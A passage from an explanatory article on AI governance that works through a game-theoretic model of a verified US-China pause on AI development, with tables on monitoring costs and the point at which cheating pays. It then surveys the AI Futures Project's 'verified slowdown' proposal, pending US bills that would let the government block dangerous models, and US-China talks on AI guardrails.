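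p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

which means p must be at least 32%. That is a surprisingly low requirement. The difficulty is that both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months, so a cheat who starts later catches up faster. Inspectors then have less time to find the violation, and more intensive inspection costs more. The table shows the result for a planned pause of three years.

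| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Value of cooperating, after paying for enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Once the last column falls below 1.0, at month 18.9, the countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. The follower is then exactly as far behind in capability as it was on the first day, so anyone watching only that gap would see no reason for the agreement to fail.

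Several factors change when the agreement ends. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds to month 31.8, when too little of the pause is left for a cheat to catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. It ends earlier, at month 10.9, if either responding to a violation takes two months or computing power doubles every three months. If the two countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, cooperating becomes safer and more valuable, and the agreement lasts to month 25.5.

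Close rivals find it hardest to agree. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months. The two countries would never sign an agreement at the standard cost of monitoring, but they could at half that cost.

Gan's dates are illustrative, and he says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. When he uses the catastrophe risks from his own scenario instead of milder ones, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At the start, an open race is so deadly that the leader would rather stay paused than restart, so the follower has no reason to fear being caught. The threat to restart becomes believable only after months of safety research make a race more survivable. If a full-speed climb carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the agreement lasts little more than a day, because avoiding the race is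 no longer worth the burden of the inspections.

Monitoring that deters cheating would also often fail to stop it. With just enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Even if monitoring used up everything both countries gain from cooperating, they would have only about a 49% chance of catching a cheat in time at the start of the pause. That risk may be acceptable between governments that calculate carefully, but not if one of them is reckless or misjudges the odds. Gan counts only the money spent on monitoring, but letting a rival's inspectors into data centers could also expose military secrets.

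The AI Futures Project has proposed an agreement of this type. Its "verified slowdown" by the United States and China would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. The plan includes a five-year pause from 2035, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. Inspections would have to become cheaper or faster as the pause went on, or the countries would have to limit chips as well as training. Cooperation has a time limit in Gan's model because computing power keeps growing, so an agreement that stopped this growth would remove the limit.

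### Bills and talks

The US Congress has not passed a law that would make developers stop at a threshold. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of December 4 that would each let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In the AI Futures Project's example, AI takes that long to go from automating software engineering to superhuman expertise. Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence outright.

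Talks between the United States and China have produced less detail. In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but didn't say what these were, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In China's account, the two countries should keep AI under human control. In Gan's game, a shared aim like this is worth having because both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but without a way to check on each other, both would still advance.
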